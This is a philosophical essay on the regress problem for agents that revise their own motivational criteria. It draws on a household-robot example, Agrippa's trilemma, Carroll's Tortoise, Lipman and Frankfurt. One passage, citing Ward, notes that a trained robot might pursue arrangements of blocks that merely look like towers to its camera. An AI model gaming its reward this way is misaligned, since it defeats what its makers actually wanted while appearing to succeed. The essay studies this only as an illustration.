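# The regress problem for agents that revise their own motivational criteria

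## What it means for an agent to revise its own motivational criteria

The regress problem for self-revising agents belongs to the philosophy of action and has a close counterpart in the theory of artificial intelligence. The problem is to explain what guides agents when they change the standards by which they choose their goals. For example, a student who has always picked courses by their prestige comes to think that interest is a better reason, and from then on picks by interest. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s what makes a motive a person's own, and much of that debate concerns cases like the student's. Computer scientists face the regress problem too when they design programs that can rewrite any part of themselves, including the part that specifies their goals.

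A *motivational criterion* is a standard by which an agent generates, selects or ranks its goals. Prestige was the student's criterion, and enrolling in a particular course was a goal. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary conversation.

### A robot that picks its own practice tasks

Suppose a household robot spends two free hours every night practising tasks it chooses itself. Tonight it sets itself the goal of stacking the wooden blocks on the table. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning machine's goal as a compact representation of what the machine is to bring about, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the robot, these are a description of the tower and a check on how much of the tower is standing.

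The robot settled on the blocks because of a rule in its program: prefer the task on which skill is rising fastest. That rule is its motivational criterion. Researchers call the quantity behind it learning progress, and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to track performance on each task over time and take the rate of change. In a simple version, with p for the success rate on a task g:

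LP(g) = | p(g, now) − p(g, a week ago) |

The absolute value bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent is again motivated to practice a skill that has begun to decay.

| Task | Success a week ago | Success now | Household requests per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the blocks | 40% | 55% | 0 |
| Load the dishwasher | 20% | 24% | 10 |
| Open the drawer | 97% | 97% | 3 |

Stacking has moved by 15 points, the dishwasher by 4 and the drawer not at all, so the robot practises stacking.

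Now let the robot replace its rule with another: prefer tasks that are useful to others. One way to put a number on usefulness is to count the requests that the robot would fail in a week. That gives 10 × 0.76 = 7.6 for the dishwasher, about 0.1 for the drawer, and zero for the blocks, which nobody has ever asked it to stack. The robot practises the dishwasher. This is a *revision* of the criterion. (For real robots the change would be harder than swapping two formulas. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), the problem of aligning human intentions with robots that learn from their own motivations remains largely unresolved.)

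The revision reduced how much the robot learns, because a task gaining 15 points a week gave way to one gaining 4, but it increased the number of requests the household can count on. Whether it was an improvement depends on the *standard* used to judge it. A standard here ranks criteria, while a criterion ranks tasks. One rule may do both jobs. For example, "maximise learning" could rank tonight's tasks and also rank rules for choosing tasks. The jobs are still distinct, and most of the trouble in this subject comes from ranking criteria.

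Roboticists have compared such rules. In *Deliberate Practice*, Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for a robot to use a limited number of practice attempts. One was to practise the skill expected to improve most, which is nearly the household robot's original rule. Their own method works out which combination of skills would bring the most reward on the whole task within the limit, and has the robot practise those. In a simulated table-clearing task, using the lower drawers gave more reward, but the robot first had to learn to close the upper ones. Under the competence rule, the robot kept to the easiest drawer, which gave the least reward, however many attempts it was allowed. Under the new method, it chose the bottom drawer once it was allowed 250 attempts.

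For anyone who needs a table cleared, this is a clear win. But Vats and colleagues scored the rules by task reward, which their method maximises, and scoring them by competence gained might have given a different result. The researchers also compared the rules themselves, while their robot chose only among skills. They both revised the rule and set the standard for judging it, and the household robot is interesting because it is supposed to do both on its own.

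### Changes that leave the criterion alone

A lot of what looks like a change of values in an agent leaves its motivational criteria unchanged. Suppose the robot finds that its towers fall less often when it grips each block by the sides, and changes its grip. It has learned a better way to build towers, but the tower is still its goal, and it still has that goal because stacking is the skill that is improving fastest.

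Or suppose a cup stands where the tower should go, so the robot adopts the goal of moving the cup. The goal is new, but the robot derived it from one it already had, and will drop the new goal if it gives up on the tower. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes how planning systems arrange goals in such layers, with broad aims at the top, more specific subgoals beneath them and executable actions at the bottom. Colas and colleagues give a more elaborate example, in which an agent decides to learn about knitting so that it can knit a friend a pullover. A machine could generate thousands of subgoals a day like this without changing its motivational criteria.

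A change of goals caused by new facts is harder to tell apart from a revision of the criteria. Suppose stacking levels off at 95 per cent while the dishwasher task starts to improve quickly, and the robot abandons the blocks to load the dishwasher every night. It is applying its old rule to this week's figures, though an observer might think it had come to care about being useful. Designers rely on this behaviour. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes SAGG-RIAC, a 2013 algorithm with a fixed rule of picking goals on which competence is changing. The rule keeps shifting the robot's practice away from what it has mastered and from what it cannot reach.

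We can separate these cases by giving the robot the same records before and after the supposed change and checking whether it ranks the tasks in the same order. If it does, its criterion has not changed, however different its behaviour looks. The test works less well on people, because their criteria are seldom explicit, whereas the robot's rule is a line of code that anyone can read. There may be no fact that settles whether the student dropped prestige as a standard or discovered that interest was what she had meant by a good course. When a criterion is as vague as "do what is most worthwhile", an observer can describe almost any revision as a discovery about what the old criterion required.

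### Guided and unguided change

The robot could switch from "skill rising fastest" to "useful to others" in more than one way. For example, it could try each criterion for a month, record how many household requests it met, and keep the criterion with the better record. This would be a *guided revision*, because the robot adopts the new criterion for being better by some standard, in this case the number of requests met.

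A memory fault could corrupt a second robot's stored rule, or a neighbour's child could change its settings file, and the result could happen to match the first robot's new rule. The two robots would behave identically from the next night on, but the second robot's change would be *unguided* because none of its own standards selected the new criterion. Slow drift is also unguided, as when small copying errors accumulate over years until the rule has become a different one.

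Calling a revision "guided" describes how it came about, not whether it was an improvement. The child's edit may leave everyone better off, and a robot can carefully guide itself to a worse criterion if its standard is bad or its records are faulty.

Teaching can lead to either guided or unguided revision. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) distinguishes "teachable" agents, which generate their own goals, though other people can influence the goal generator through demonstrations, descriptions, instructions or feedback. If the household robot already has a standard that gives weight to what its owner tells it, and it changes its criterion because the owner's advice meets that standard, the revision is guided. If the owner opens the file and overwrites the rule, the revision is unguided for the robot, even though the owner followed a standard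 of their own.

For human beings, the corresponding contrast is between reconsidering one's motives and having someone else tamper with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives brainwashing and addiction as the favourite examples of what undermines self-government, and reports that philosophers disagree about why they do. On one family of accounts, self-government is the capacity to evaluate one's motives in light of everything else one believes and desires, and to adjust them accordingly. On these accounts, a woman whose upbringing took away her ability to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers". On accounts that the encyclopedia calls coherentist, a person governs herself if her present motives agree with her own point of view, wherever that point of view came from. A coherentist can therefore hold that a brainwashed convert governs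 herself as much as a reflective one, provided that each convert's motives agree with her point of view. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but the view has serious defenders.

The regress problem concerns revision guided by a standard. A memory fault can change an agent's criteria without any standard, so the question of what justifies the standard does not arise.

### Reward, utility functions and self-modification

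Writers on artificial agents usually describe motivational criteria in terms of rewards and utility functions. A *reward* is a number that a learning machine receives after it acts and uses to adjust what it does next. For example, the physical robot built by Vats and colleagues practised a movement by trying six variants, receiving a pass or fail signal for each, and centring its next round of attempts on the better half. More generally, the machine learns to maximise a running total of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is no greater than 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Colas and colleagues point out that in the traditional set-up the machine receives rewards without having access to the function that computes them.

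A *utility function* is a formal rule that defines what an agent is to maximise by assigning a number to every possible outcome, or to every possible history of the world. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest sum. Unlike reward, which arrives after the event and depends on what happened, a utility function also covers outcomes that have not happened and may never happen. This matters for an agent considering a change of criterion, because it has to compare the future in which it makes the change with the future in which it doesn't.

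Ward (2025) warns in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* against inferring an agent's criterion from the reward used to train it, because the trained agent may not have adopted the reward function as its goal. For example, a robot whose makers reward it when a camera registers a tower could end up pursuing either towers or arrangements of blocks that look like towers from the camera's position. The robot may receive exactly the same reward during training in either case.

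*Self-modification* occurs when an agent changes its own program or stored settings through its own operation. The extent of the change varies widely. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a robot that has corrected a coarse error in its grasp but still makes subtler ones. The useful next step may be extra checks by touch, a finer reward, or a new rule for editing its skills. Extra touch checks leave the robot's criterion unchanged, a different reward may shift what it ends up pursuing, and a rule for editing skills governs later changes. Self-modification and revision of a criterion can therefore occur together, but either can also occur without the other. The household robot can rewrite its gripper code every night and always keep the same criterion, while the student revised hers without access to any code.

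### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers would readily call the household robot autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper treats this as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In one of its examples, a program that can only call a calculator still has high autonomy because it works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a scale that runs from systems that act only as their principal (the person or people in charge) dictates to systems that perform every task without oversight or control.

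Philosophers generally use "autonomy" to mean self-governance, or acting on standards that are one's own. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, calls the engineering notion "oddly weak" because it assumes a fixed purpose by which to judge the agent's actions and requires only that the agent can serve that purpose alone. He contrasts this with Kant's idea of giving oneself the law, which means deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. For Totschnig, an agent with a predetermined and immutable purpose lacks this kind of autonomy, however well it manages by itself.

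Suppose the robot is left in a laboratory for a year with its blocks, its dishwasher and a power supply. It chooses what to practise each night without human intervention, which puts it at the top of the engineers' scale of autonomy for that work. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case on a smaller scale, in which agents left on a simulated island occupied themselves for thirty hours without an assigned task, though most of them began with a file describing them as curious. Yet every choice the robot makes follows from a rule that an engineer wrote beforehand. The robot cannot examine the rule, so it lacks the capacity to evaluate and adjust its motives. It also fails the coherentists' more lenient test, because it has no point of view on the rule for the rule to be in harmony with. The robot is therefore highly autonomous in the engineering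 sense but has almost no autonomy in the philosophical sense.

The opposite combination is also possible. A robot that must ask permission before every movement has little autonomy in the engineering sense, but it is a much better candidate for self-governance if it has examined its motivational criterion and replaced it according to its own judgment.

Self-governance may not be the same as the power to revise one's motivational criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict coherentists allow that a person can govern herself while acting on desires so central to who she is that she could not will to resist them. Still, the power to revise is the most obvious thing the household robot lacks, and researchers mostly leave it out of their models. Ward observes that they often assume AI agents have fixed goals, whereas a system able to reflect on its goals might change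 them by doing so.

Suppose the robot gains this power and replaces "skill rising fastest" with "useful to others" because the new criterion is better by some standard of its own. If that standard is fixed, the robot never chose what governs all its other choices. If the standard is also open to revision, the robot seems to need a further standard to guide that revision. How can an agent revise its motivational criteria under its own guidance if every revision relies on a standard that the revision does not examine?

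## The regress argument and its possible endings

The regress argument combines four claims about an agent that revises its own motivational criteria. Each claim looks reasonable alone, but no agent can satisfy all four.

1. *Guidance.* Whenever an agent makes a guided revision, some standard of the agent's counts the new criterion as better than the old one.
2. *Order.* No standard guides its own revision, either directly or by way of other standards that it guides.
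3. *Openness.* With the standards it already has, the agent could make a guided revision of any of its criteria or standards.
4. *Finitude.* The agent has a finite number of criteria and standards.

Suppose the household robot has five standards, including its rule for choosing tasks. By Openness, it could revise that rule under guidance, and by Guidance, this takes another standard, such as the number of household requests met. The same is true of the request count, so there must be another standard above it, and another above that. By Order, the robot can't go back to a standard it has already used, so it has none left to guide a revision of the fifth. The same reasoning applies if the robot has five thousand standards.

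Anyone who keeps Guidance, Order and Finitude must therefore give up Openness and accept that the agent has a *top-level standard*, one that guides revisions and has no standard above it.

Even if every revision leaves some standard unexamined, there need not be one standard that every revision leaves unexamined. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, recall a similar warning from Kant that even if every event has a cause, there need not be one cause of everything. They add that every mammal has a mother, but no animal is the mother of all mammals. Suppose the robot's top-level standard in March is the request count. In April its owner adds a standard about breakages to its settings file, and in May the robot uses the new standard to revise the request count. The robot had a top-level standard in each of those months, but not the same one throughout. The argument shows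 that there is a top-level standard at any given moment, but we would need a further argument to show that there is a permanent one.

### Five ways for the series to end

Philosophers know this pattern best from the theory of knowledge. Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a man who believes there is a poisonous snake under his bed because a neighbour told him so. The neighbour got a text message from the police, who heard from the director of the zoo, who heard from the curator of the reptile house. The ancient sceptics held that anyone pressed for reasons like this can only go on for ever, stop somewhere, or go round in a circle. Philosophers call these three options Agrippa's trilemma. Stopping looks arbitrary, because a person who can say why he stopped at the curator has given one more reason and so hasn't stopped.

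Criteria allow more endings than beliefs do in the trilemma, because a standard can change without anyone having a reason for the change.

| Ending | In the household robot | Claim given up |
|---|---|---|
| An endless series | Every standard has another above it | Finitude |
| An unalterable top | The request count sits in memory that the robot cannot write to | Openness |
| A standard that judges itself | The robot replaces the request count if, by that same count, the replacement does better | Order |
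| Mutual support without a top | The robot judges its request count by breakages, and its limit on breakages by requests | Order |
| A change that nothing guides | The top-level standard drifts, or a fault alters it | Openness |

The unguided ending requires the least explanation, because nothing selected the new standard. But the agent's most important standard is then an accident from the agent's own point of view, and everything the agent later does with care rests on it. Choosing at random doesn't help much. If a rule tells the agent to draw a new standard from a list whenever it is stuck, the rule guides the draw and only the result is unguided, so the rule itself now needs an explanation.

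Aristotle ended the regress of proof by holding that some things are known without proof, and he reasoned similarly about purposes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* recounts, he held that if we wanted everything for the sake of something else, all desire would be "futile and vain", so there must be a highest good that we want for itself. This ends a chain of goals like the robot's, in which it moves the cup to clear a space to build the tower, but it doesn't end the regress of criteria. An agent with a highest good can still ask whether to exchange it for another, and it would need some standard for deciding.

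### Four questions about the last standard

Suppose the student who gave up prestige for interest compared the two rules by asking which of her old courses she still remembered. Lasting memory was the standard that guided her revision. We might ask four questions about this standard, which discussions of "the regress" tend to conflate.

We might ask what guided the change, and the answer is the standard of lasting memory. We might also ask what gives that standard *agential authority*, the standing that makes a change guided by it count as her own doing. A third question is what justifies the standard, since remembering a course may be a poor sign that it was worth taking. Finally, we might ask where it came from, and learn that she picked it up from a teacher at school.

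Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Suppose the student discovers that she has been judging everything, including the switch to interest, by what would impress her father, and that she hates this about herself. Her father's approval still explains the revision, but it has a weak claim to authority as her own standard. A miser may have thought about his life and firmly endorse his rule of never spending money. The rule then has as much authority for him as any rule could, but it is still a bad rule. A justified standard can also lack authority. There may be excellent reasons for the student to judge courses by how they affect her health, but if she is indifferent to her health, that standard isn't hers.

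A rule's origin does not determine whether the rule is good. The first robot reached its rule through a month of trials, and the second got the same rule when the neighbour's child altered its settings. If the rule is good for the first robot, it is equally good for the second. Whether a rule's origin affects its authority is more controversial, as the dispute over the brainwashed convert showed.

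An ending can be satisfactory for one question and useless for another. Putting the request count in read-only memory fully answers the question of guidance, and the answer about origin is simply that an engineer put it there. But this doesn't address whether the count is a good standard or whether it is in any sense the robot's own. Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, who made two of the best-known proposals for ending the regress in human beings, were mainly concerned with authority.

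### Three senses of "fixed"

The word "fixed" is just as slippery. Imagine three robots that have all used the request count as their top-level standard for ten years.

One robot stores the count in read-only memory. The count is an *unalterable standard*, meaning that no operation of the robot can change it, though an engineer with physical access could.

Another robot stores its standard, the count of requests met, in an ordinary file, but its program can change that file only when the current standard favours the replacement. Suppose the robot works out that ranking rules by how many urgent requests they met would lead it to meet more requests of every kind. The replacement is then better by the old standard, so the program can adopt it. This is a *self-licensed change*, which the Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, permits. The robot's standard is fixed only in the sense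 that the program cannot change it on any other basis.

The last robot also stores its standard in an ordinary file, with no special protection. It has never changed the file because no occasion has come up.

An observer who watched the three robots for those ten years would see no difference between them. They differ in what would happen under conditions that have not occurred, so a long record of stability is poor evidence that a standard is unalterable. We can't use the regress argument to identify which robot we have either, because it shows that at a given moment some standard has no other standard above it, and this is true of all three.

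Self-licensing is a weaker defence of a standard than it sounds, because nearly every standard of the form "get as much of this as possible" rates highly by its own measure. A rule of meeting requests does well when judged by the number of requests met, and a miser's rule does well when judged by money saved. A standard that passes its own test may be consistent and still be bad.

### Whether guidance needs a further standard

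Guidance, as stated above, requires a standard that favours the new criterion. It is tempting to require more, namely a further standard that directs the agent to apply the first one. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 what is wrong with this. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid:

- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match one another.
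- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise asks him to treat it as a reader who accepts premises A and B but has not yet accepted (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant C, and the Tortoise gladly does. But it must now accept Z only if A, B and C together lead to Z, which is a further statement, D. The Tortoise grants that as well. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing in his notebook, and the Tortoise reckons they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

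The Tortoise will add any number of statements to the list, but it never draws a conclusion from them. Drawing a conclusion is an action, and adding statements does not accomplish it. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, argued more generally that learning to infer "is learning to do something" and that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a human activity.

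The robot's case is similar. Its memory contains the line "prefer the rule under which more requests are met". If the robot merely stored lines, adding "act on the line above" would give it one more line to store. The standard is effective because the processor runs the comparison and acts on the result. A standard can therefore guide an agent without a second standard to put it into effect, so the demanding version of Guidance is false.

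Carroll's point stops a regress of application, in which an agent could never use a standard without first consulting another. It doesn't stop the regress of revision, because the robot still needs some basis for judging that a replacement for the request count is better.

There is also a drawback, because a standing disposition has replaced the extra premise. The robot is built to run the comparison and act on it, and the student tends to be moved by reasons she finds convincing. These dispositions partly function as a top-level standard but don't appear on any list of standards, so an agent that searched its files for whatever governs it might overlook them. They may still be changeable. The student could train herself to be slower to act on a convincing reason, but she would do so because she found some reason for it convincing.

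Some philosophers would go further and conclude that such a disposition can't be knowledge of facts or rules at all. Intellectualists dispute this, holding roughly that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath (2013) argues that the regress arguments against intellectualism fail, including a new one that he considers the most basic and plausible. We can stay neutral because the regress argument in this section needs only the weaker point that some part of an agent must operate without the agent first consulting a rule about it.

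### When an endless series is harmless

Giving up Finitude may be reasonable, because some endless series are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the natural numbers. Every number has a successor, and few people object to that. An endless series of past events, each caused by an earlier one, is more troubling because we have evidence that past time is finite. The two series have the same structure, but the second is objectionable because of something we know independently about time.

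A robot's memory is finite, so it can hold only finitely many standards written out one by one. It could instead store a procedure for producing new standards as needed, without limit. But that procedure would then govern every standard it produced, and we would still have to ask whether the robot could revise the procedure.

A series can also be troubling because each member depends on the next for what it has. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Everyone gets the sugar, but it seems to have come from nowhere. According to the philosopher Ricki Bliss, whom the encyclopedia quotes, whether such a series is vicious depends on what we wanted it to explain. The series explains how each person got the sugar, but not why there is any sugar in the series at all.

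One of the four questions is what guided each revision. In an endless series of standards, the answer is always the next standard up. If authority works like borrowed sugar, so that a standard has authority only because the agent selected it using a higher standard that has authority, then an endless series never explains where the authority came from. The same is true of justification if each standard's only justification comes from the one above. Someone who accepts an endless series must therefore either deny that authority and justification work this way or accept that nothing explains why the series has any authority or justification.

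It also matters whether the agent must complete the series before it acts. If it had to examine every standard first, it would never act, but there is no difficulty if it only needs to be able to examine one more standard when it has cause to.

### Deciding how to decide

A similar regress arises in economics. A person with limited time can't always work out the best action, so it makes sense to choose a good method of deciding. But choosing the best method may be as hard as choosing the best action, and choosing a method for choosing methods may be as hard again. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) treats this regress precisely and asks whether a model of such a person can ever be complete.

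In one of his examples, an agent chooses between two actions. The first pays $100. The second pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent has all the information it needs to work out whether the number is prime, but has not done the calculation. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, the second action is worth $100 on average, the same as the first. Knowing the answer would raise the average to $150, because the agent would choose the second action if the number was not prime and the first if it was. Testing the number is therefore worth up to $50 to an agent that cares only about average winnings. But the agent may not know what the test will cost, or whether its calculator can run it. It could buy a book of algorithms, but then it would have to judge whether the book was worth the price.

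Lipman builds this up in levels. He starts with the set of actions, D₀, and a set of possibilities, S₀, that represents what the agent is unsure of. The next set, D₁, contains every procedure for reducing that uncertainty before acting, as well as the original actions. Since the agent may be unsure about the procedures, Lipman adds further possibilities, S₁, which make room for further procedures, D₂, and so on. The regress stops if the process reaches a fixed point, a set of options D and a set of possibilities S such that

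D = D(S)

where D(S) is the set of all procedures for reducing the uncertainty in S. At that point the agent's options include every way of improving its view of its options, and S covers all its uncertainty about them.

Whether there is a fixed point depends on what computations the agent can perform. If it could perform every conceivable computation, there would be no fixed point, because the possible computations on a set of possibilities always outnumber the possibilities, much as a set has more subsets than members. Lipman therefore limits how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. This restriction is mild, since the limit may be infinite. He also requires that adding new options never changes how the agent regards the old ones.

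Even then, going through all the finite levels is generally not enough. For example, a procedure might perform a new computation from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but it becomes an option once all the finite levels are in place. Lipman shows that strong extra restrictions would rule out such cases, for instance if every computation had finitely many possible results, drew on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and belonged to a procedure with a bounded number of steps. Without such restrictions, he continues the construction past the finite levels into transfinite ones and proves that it always has a fixed point. The modeller can then assume without inconsistency that the agent picks the option it perceives as best.

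This answers the economists' problem, but the proof establishes that a fixed point exists without showing how to construct it. The modeller works through the long regress, and Lipman doesn't suppose that the agent does. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent always has some uncertainty left.

Lipman's result has a more serious limitation for an agent that revises its criteria. His agent may be unsure what its preferences imply, but it never replaces them. It also chooses whatever it perceives as best at every level, and Lipman argues that we have no alternative but to assume this. His regress therefore ends with a standing disposition in place, as Carroll's did. He has shown that an endless series of questions about methods can be harmless when the agent's preferences stay fixed, but the robot's problem begins when its preferences change.

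In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin (2014) notes that people stop deliberating about how to decide after finitely many steps, and asks what makes it rational to stop. Lin's answer, roughly, is that an agent may stop when thinking further about how to decide is no longer clearly better than acting. Lin connects this with the theory of adaptive rationality, which judges a way of deciding by how well it suits the agent's circumstances. A shopper who buys the first decent kettle may be deciding well even if she has never compared that method with others.

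Lin's approach suits criteria better than Lipman's because it allows a standard to be a reasonable stopping place even if the agent has not certified it. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses a related strategy of weakening the norms of rationality for agents with limited minds. We could, for example, require the robot to examine a standard only when something has gone wrong with that standard, rather than examine every standard. Its top-level standard would then be fixed only in the sense that it could be changed but had not been. But the robot would need some way of judging what has "gone wrong" or is "clearly better", and an agent that had revised all its criteria might no longer agree with its earlier self about when to stop.

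### A chain whose far end hardly matters

One more defence of endless series comes from the theory of belief, where infinitists hold that an unending chain of reasons can justify a belief. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's chapter opens the book *Fading Foundations*, and simple arithmetic shows how a foundation's influence on a belief could fade as the chain of reasons gets longer.

Go back to the snake, and suppose every link in the chain of reasons has the same strength. If the reason is true, the belief it supports has a probability of 0.9. If the reason is false, the belief could still be true by luck, with a probability of 0.2. Writing A₀ for the belief about the snake, A₁ for the reason behind it, and so on, we have for each link

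P(Aₙ) = 0.9 × P(Aₙ₊₁) + 0.2 × (1 − P(Aₙ₊₁)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(Aₙ₊₁)

Any change in the probability of a reason therefore changes the probability of the belief it supports by only 0.7 times as much. After ten links, the change is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, of its original size.

| Links in the chain | Probability of the snake if the last reason is true | If the last reason is false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
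| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.555 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.001 |

With ten links, whether the curator was right makes almost no difference. As the chain grows, the probability of the snake approaches two thirds regardless of what is at the far end, and in an endless chain, which has no far end, it is exactly two thirds. This refutes the objection that nothing in the chain can have a definite probability until we reach the last reason.

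The critic can reply that the calculation assumes the figures 0.9 and 0.2 at every link. Those figures need justification too, so part of the burden has moved from the end of the chain to the links. How quickly the last reason's influence fades also depends on how loose the links are. With 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.2, the last reason would keep about 82 per cent of its influence after ten links, and with 1 and 0 it would keep all of it.

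This result is about beliefs, and it applies to criteria only by analogy, because a criterion such as "prefer tasks that are useful to others" is neither true nor probable. We would have to reinterpret the figures, for instance as a 0.9 chance that a standard favours helpfulness if the standard above it does, and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. On that reading, replacing the top standard in a ten-link stack would change the chance that the robot practises something helpful tonight by less than three percentage points.

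The analogy is most plausible for people, whose general principles often constrain their particular choices only loosely. It is least plausible for a program with exact rules, where changing one line at the top can change everything beneath it. Even when the constraints are loose, the arithmetic measures only how much a remote standard affects what the agent does. The student could say she stands for a standard that has almost no effect on her choices, while most of them depend on her father's approval, a standard she would disown.

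## Frankfurt: higher-order desires, commitment and wholeheartedness

The student who gave up prestige wanted to take interesting courses, and she also wanted to be moved by interest when she enrolled. This second desire is a *higher-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on such desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson reprinted the paper alongside a critical reply in *Free Will* (1982).

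Frankfurt was mainly trying to explain agential authority. If a higher-order desire makes the student's interest her own motive, we can ask what makes the higher-order desire her own. Frankfurt answered this in 1971, 1987 and 1992, and he changed his answer considerably each time.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be her will. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew how the craving felt, so he wants to crave the drug but doesn't want to take it. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will, which goes further than the doctor's wish. Frankfurt holds that only beings with such volitions are persons.

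He illustrates this with addicts who have the same physical dependence and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Because he has sided with that desire, he can say that the craving moves him against his will, although in a plain sense it is his.

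The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton can be intelligent and plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether to want it. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that this man's will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he preferred, but that he takes the drug freely because he has made the craving his own. If that is right, a motive can have authority for an agent who cannot revise it.

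### The commitment that "resounds"

Suppose a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. We can then ask whether he also wants to have this second-order volition, and according to Frankfurt's 1971 essay, there is no theoretical limit to such questions. A person could refuse to side with any desire until he had formed another desire about it, and if he never stopped, he would have no settled will. Only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from doing this.

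Frankfurt argues that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through every higher order, settling them all at once. If a man sides with his desire to concentrate, without reservation or conflict, he can properly reply that the question about a third-order desire does not arise. Frankfurt says we can take the commitment either to implicitly generate an endless series of confirming desires or to remove the point of asking about them. He thinks it relatively unimportant which we choose.

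The difference between the two readings matters more for the regress. An endless series would mean giving up Finitude, and it could not give the original commitment any authority, since each confirming desire would exist only because of that commitment. The solution therefore depends on the other reading, in which the man has a top-level standard and no question about it remains.

Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them special status. A person might not care which of his second-order desires won, and he would then be a wanton one level higher. Calling his commitment "decisive" doesn't help if this only means that he refuses to go any higher, because stopping there is arbitrary. If it means something more, then that extra element, rather than the second-order desire,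 is what gives a desire special status. A person could also commit himself to a course of action just as well as to a desire.

Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that nobody can simply decide that no questions remain. If something is unresolved, an observant person will still see the questions it raises. Stopping because one is too tired to go on gives no authority to the desires at which one stops, just as refusing to consider an opponent's view doesn't settle who has won the argument.

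Frankfurt can partly answer Piper. An observer can reasonably ask whether the man's work deserves his concentration, but that question is about justification. A desire can be the man's own even if the work is worthless. Frankfurt says openly that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and on any basis whatever. But this doesn't answer Watson, who objects that nothing makes the commitment more the man's own than his other desires.

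Piper argues that if people consisted of layers of desire, doubts about the worth of each layer would leave them unable to commit to anything. Most people can commit to things, so she thinks that this view of people is psychologically wrong and that we need criteria for judging whether final ends are rational.

### Checking a sum

Frankfurt gives his next answer in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988; first published in 1987), where he compares making a commitment to checking a sum. Suppose a shopkeeper adds up the day's takings, then adds them again to be safe and gets the same total. She could have made a mistake both times, and any further check could also be mistaken. But if she makes a mistake in one addition out of 20, and her mistakes are independent, both additions will be wrong only once in 400 times. She will get the same wrong total twice even less often. At some point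 she is confident of the result and stops, and she has a reason for stopping that a shopkeeper who stopped out of boredom would lack.

On this account, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Such a commitment "resounds" in the sense that she can expect every accurate review to confirm it. This improves on the 1971 answer because it distinguishes stopping with confidence from merely giving up.

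Identification may not require so much confidence, according to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone could side with an answer and decide that it needs no more checking, while suspecting that she might later reverse that decision. Many people make their most serious commitments in roughly this way.

The comparison has another difficulty. The takings have a correct total, and a second addition is evidence of it because it could have produced a different figure. It is much less clear what would make the result correct when the student reviews her preference for interest over prestige. Her reviews also may not be independent. If she always judges by what would impress her father, a hundred reviews will agree, much as a badly adjusted scale shows the same wrong weight every time.

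The 1987 account also relies on the person making a decision. David Velleman objected in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that mental events such as decisions cannot fill the agent's role, because they can occur in a person without his participation. In his example, a man meets an old friend to resolve a minor difference, replies more and more sharply, and parts from him in anger. He later realises that his grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, which had made his replies sharper. The resolution was his and it affected what he did, but he wasn't directing it. If a decision speaks for him only when he identifies with it, he needs a further act of identification, and the regress starts again.

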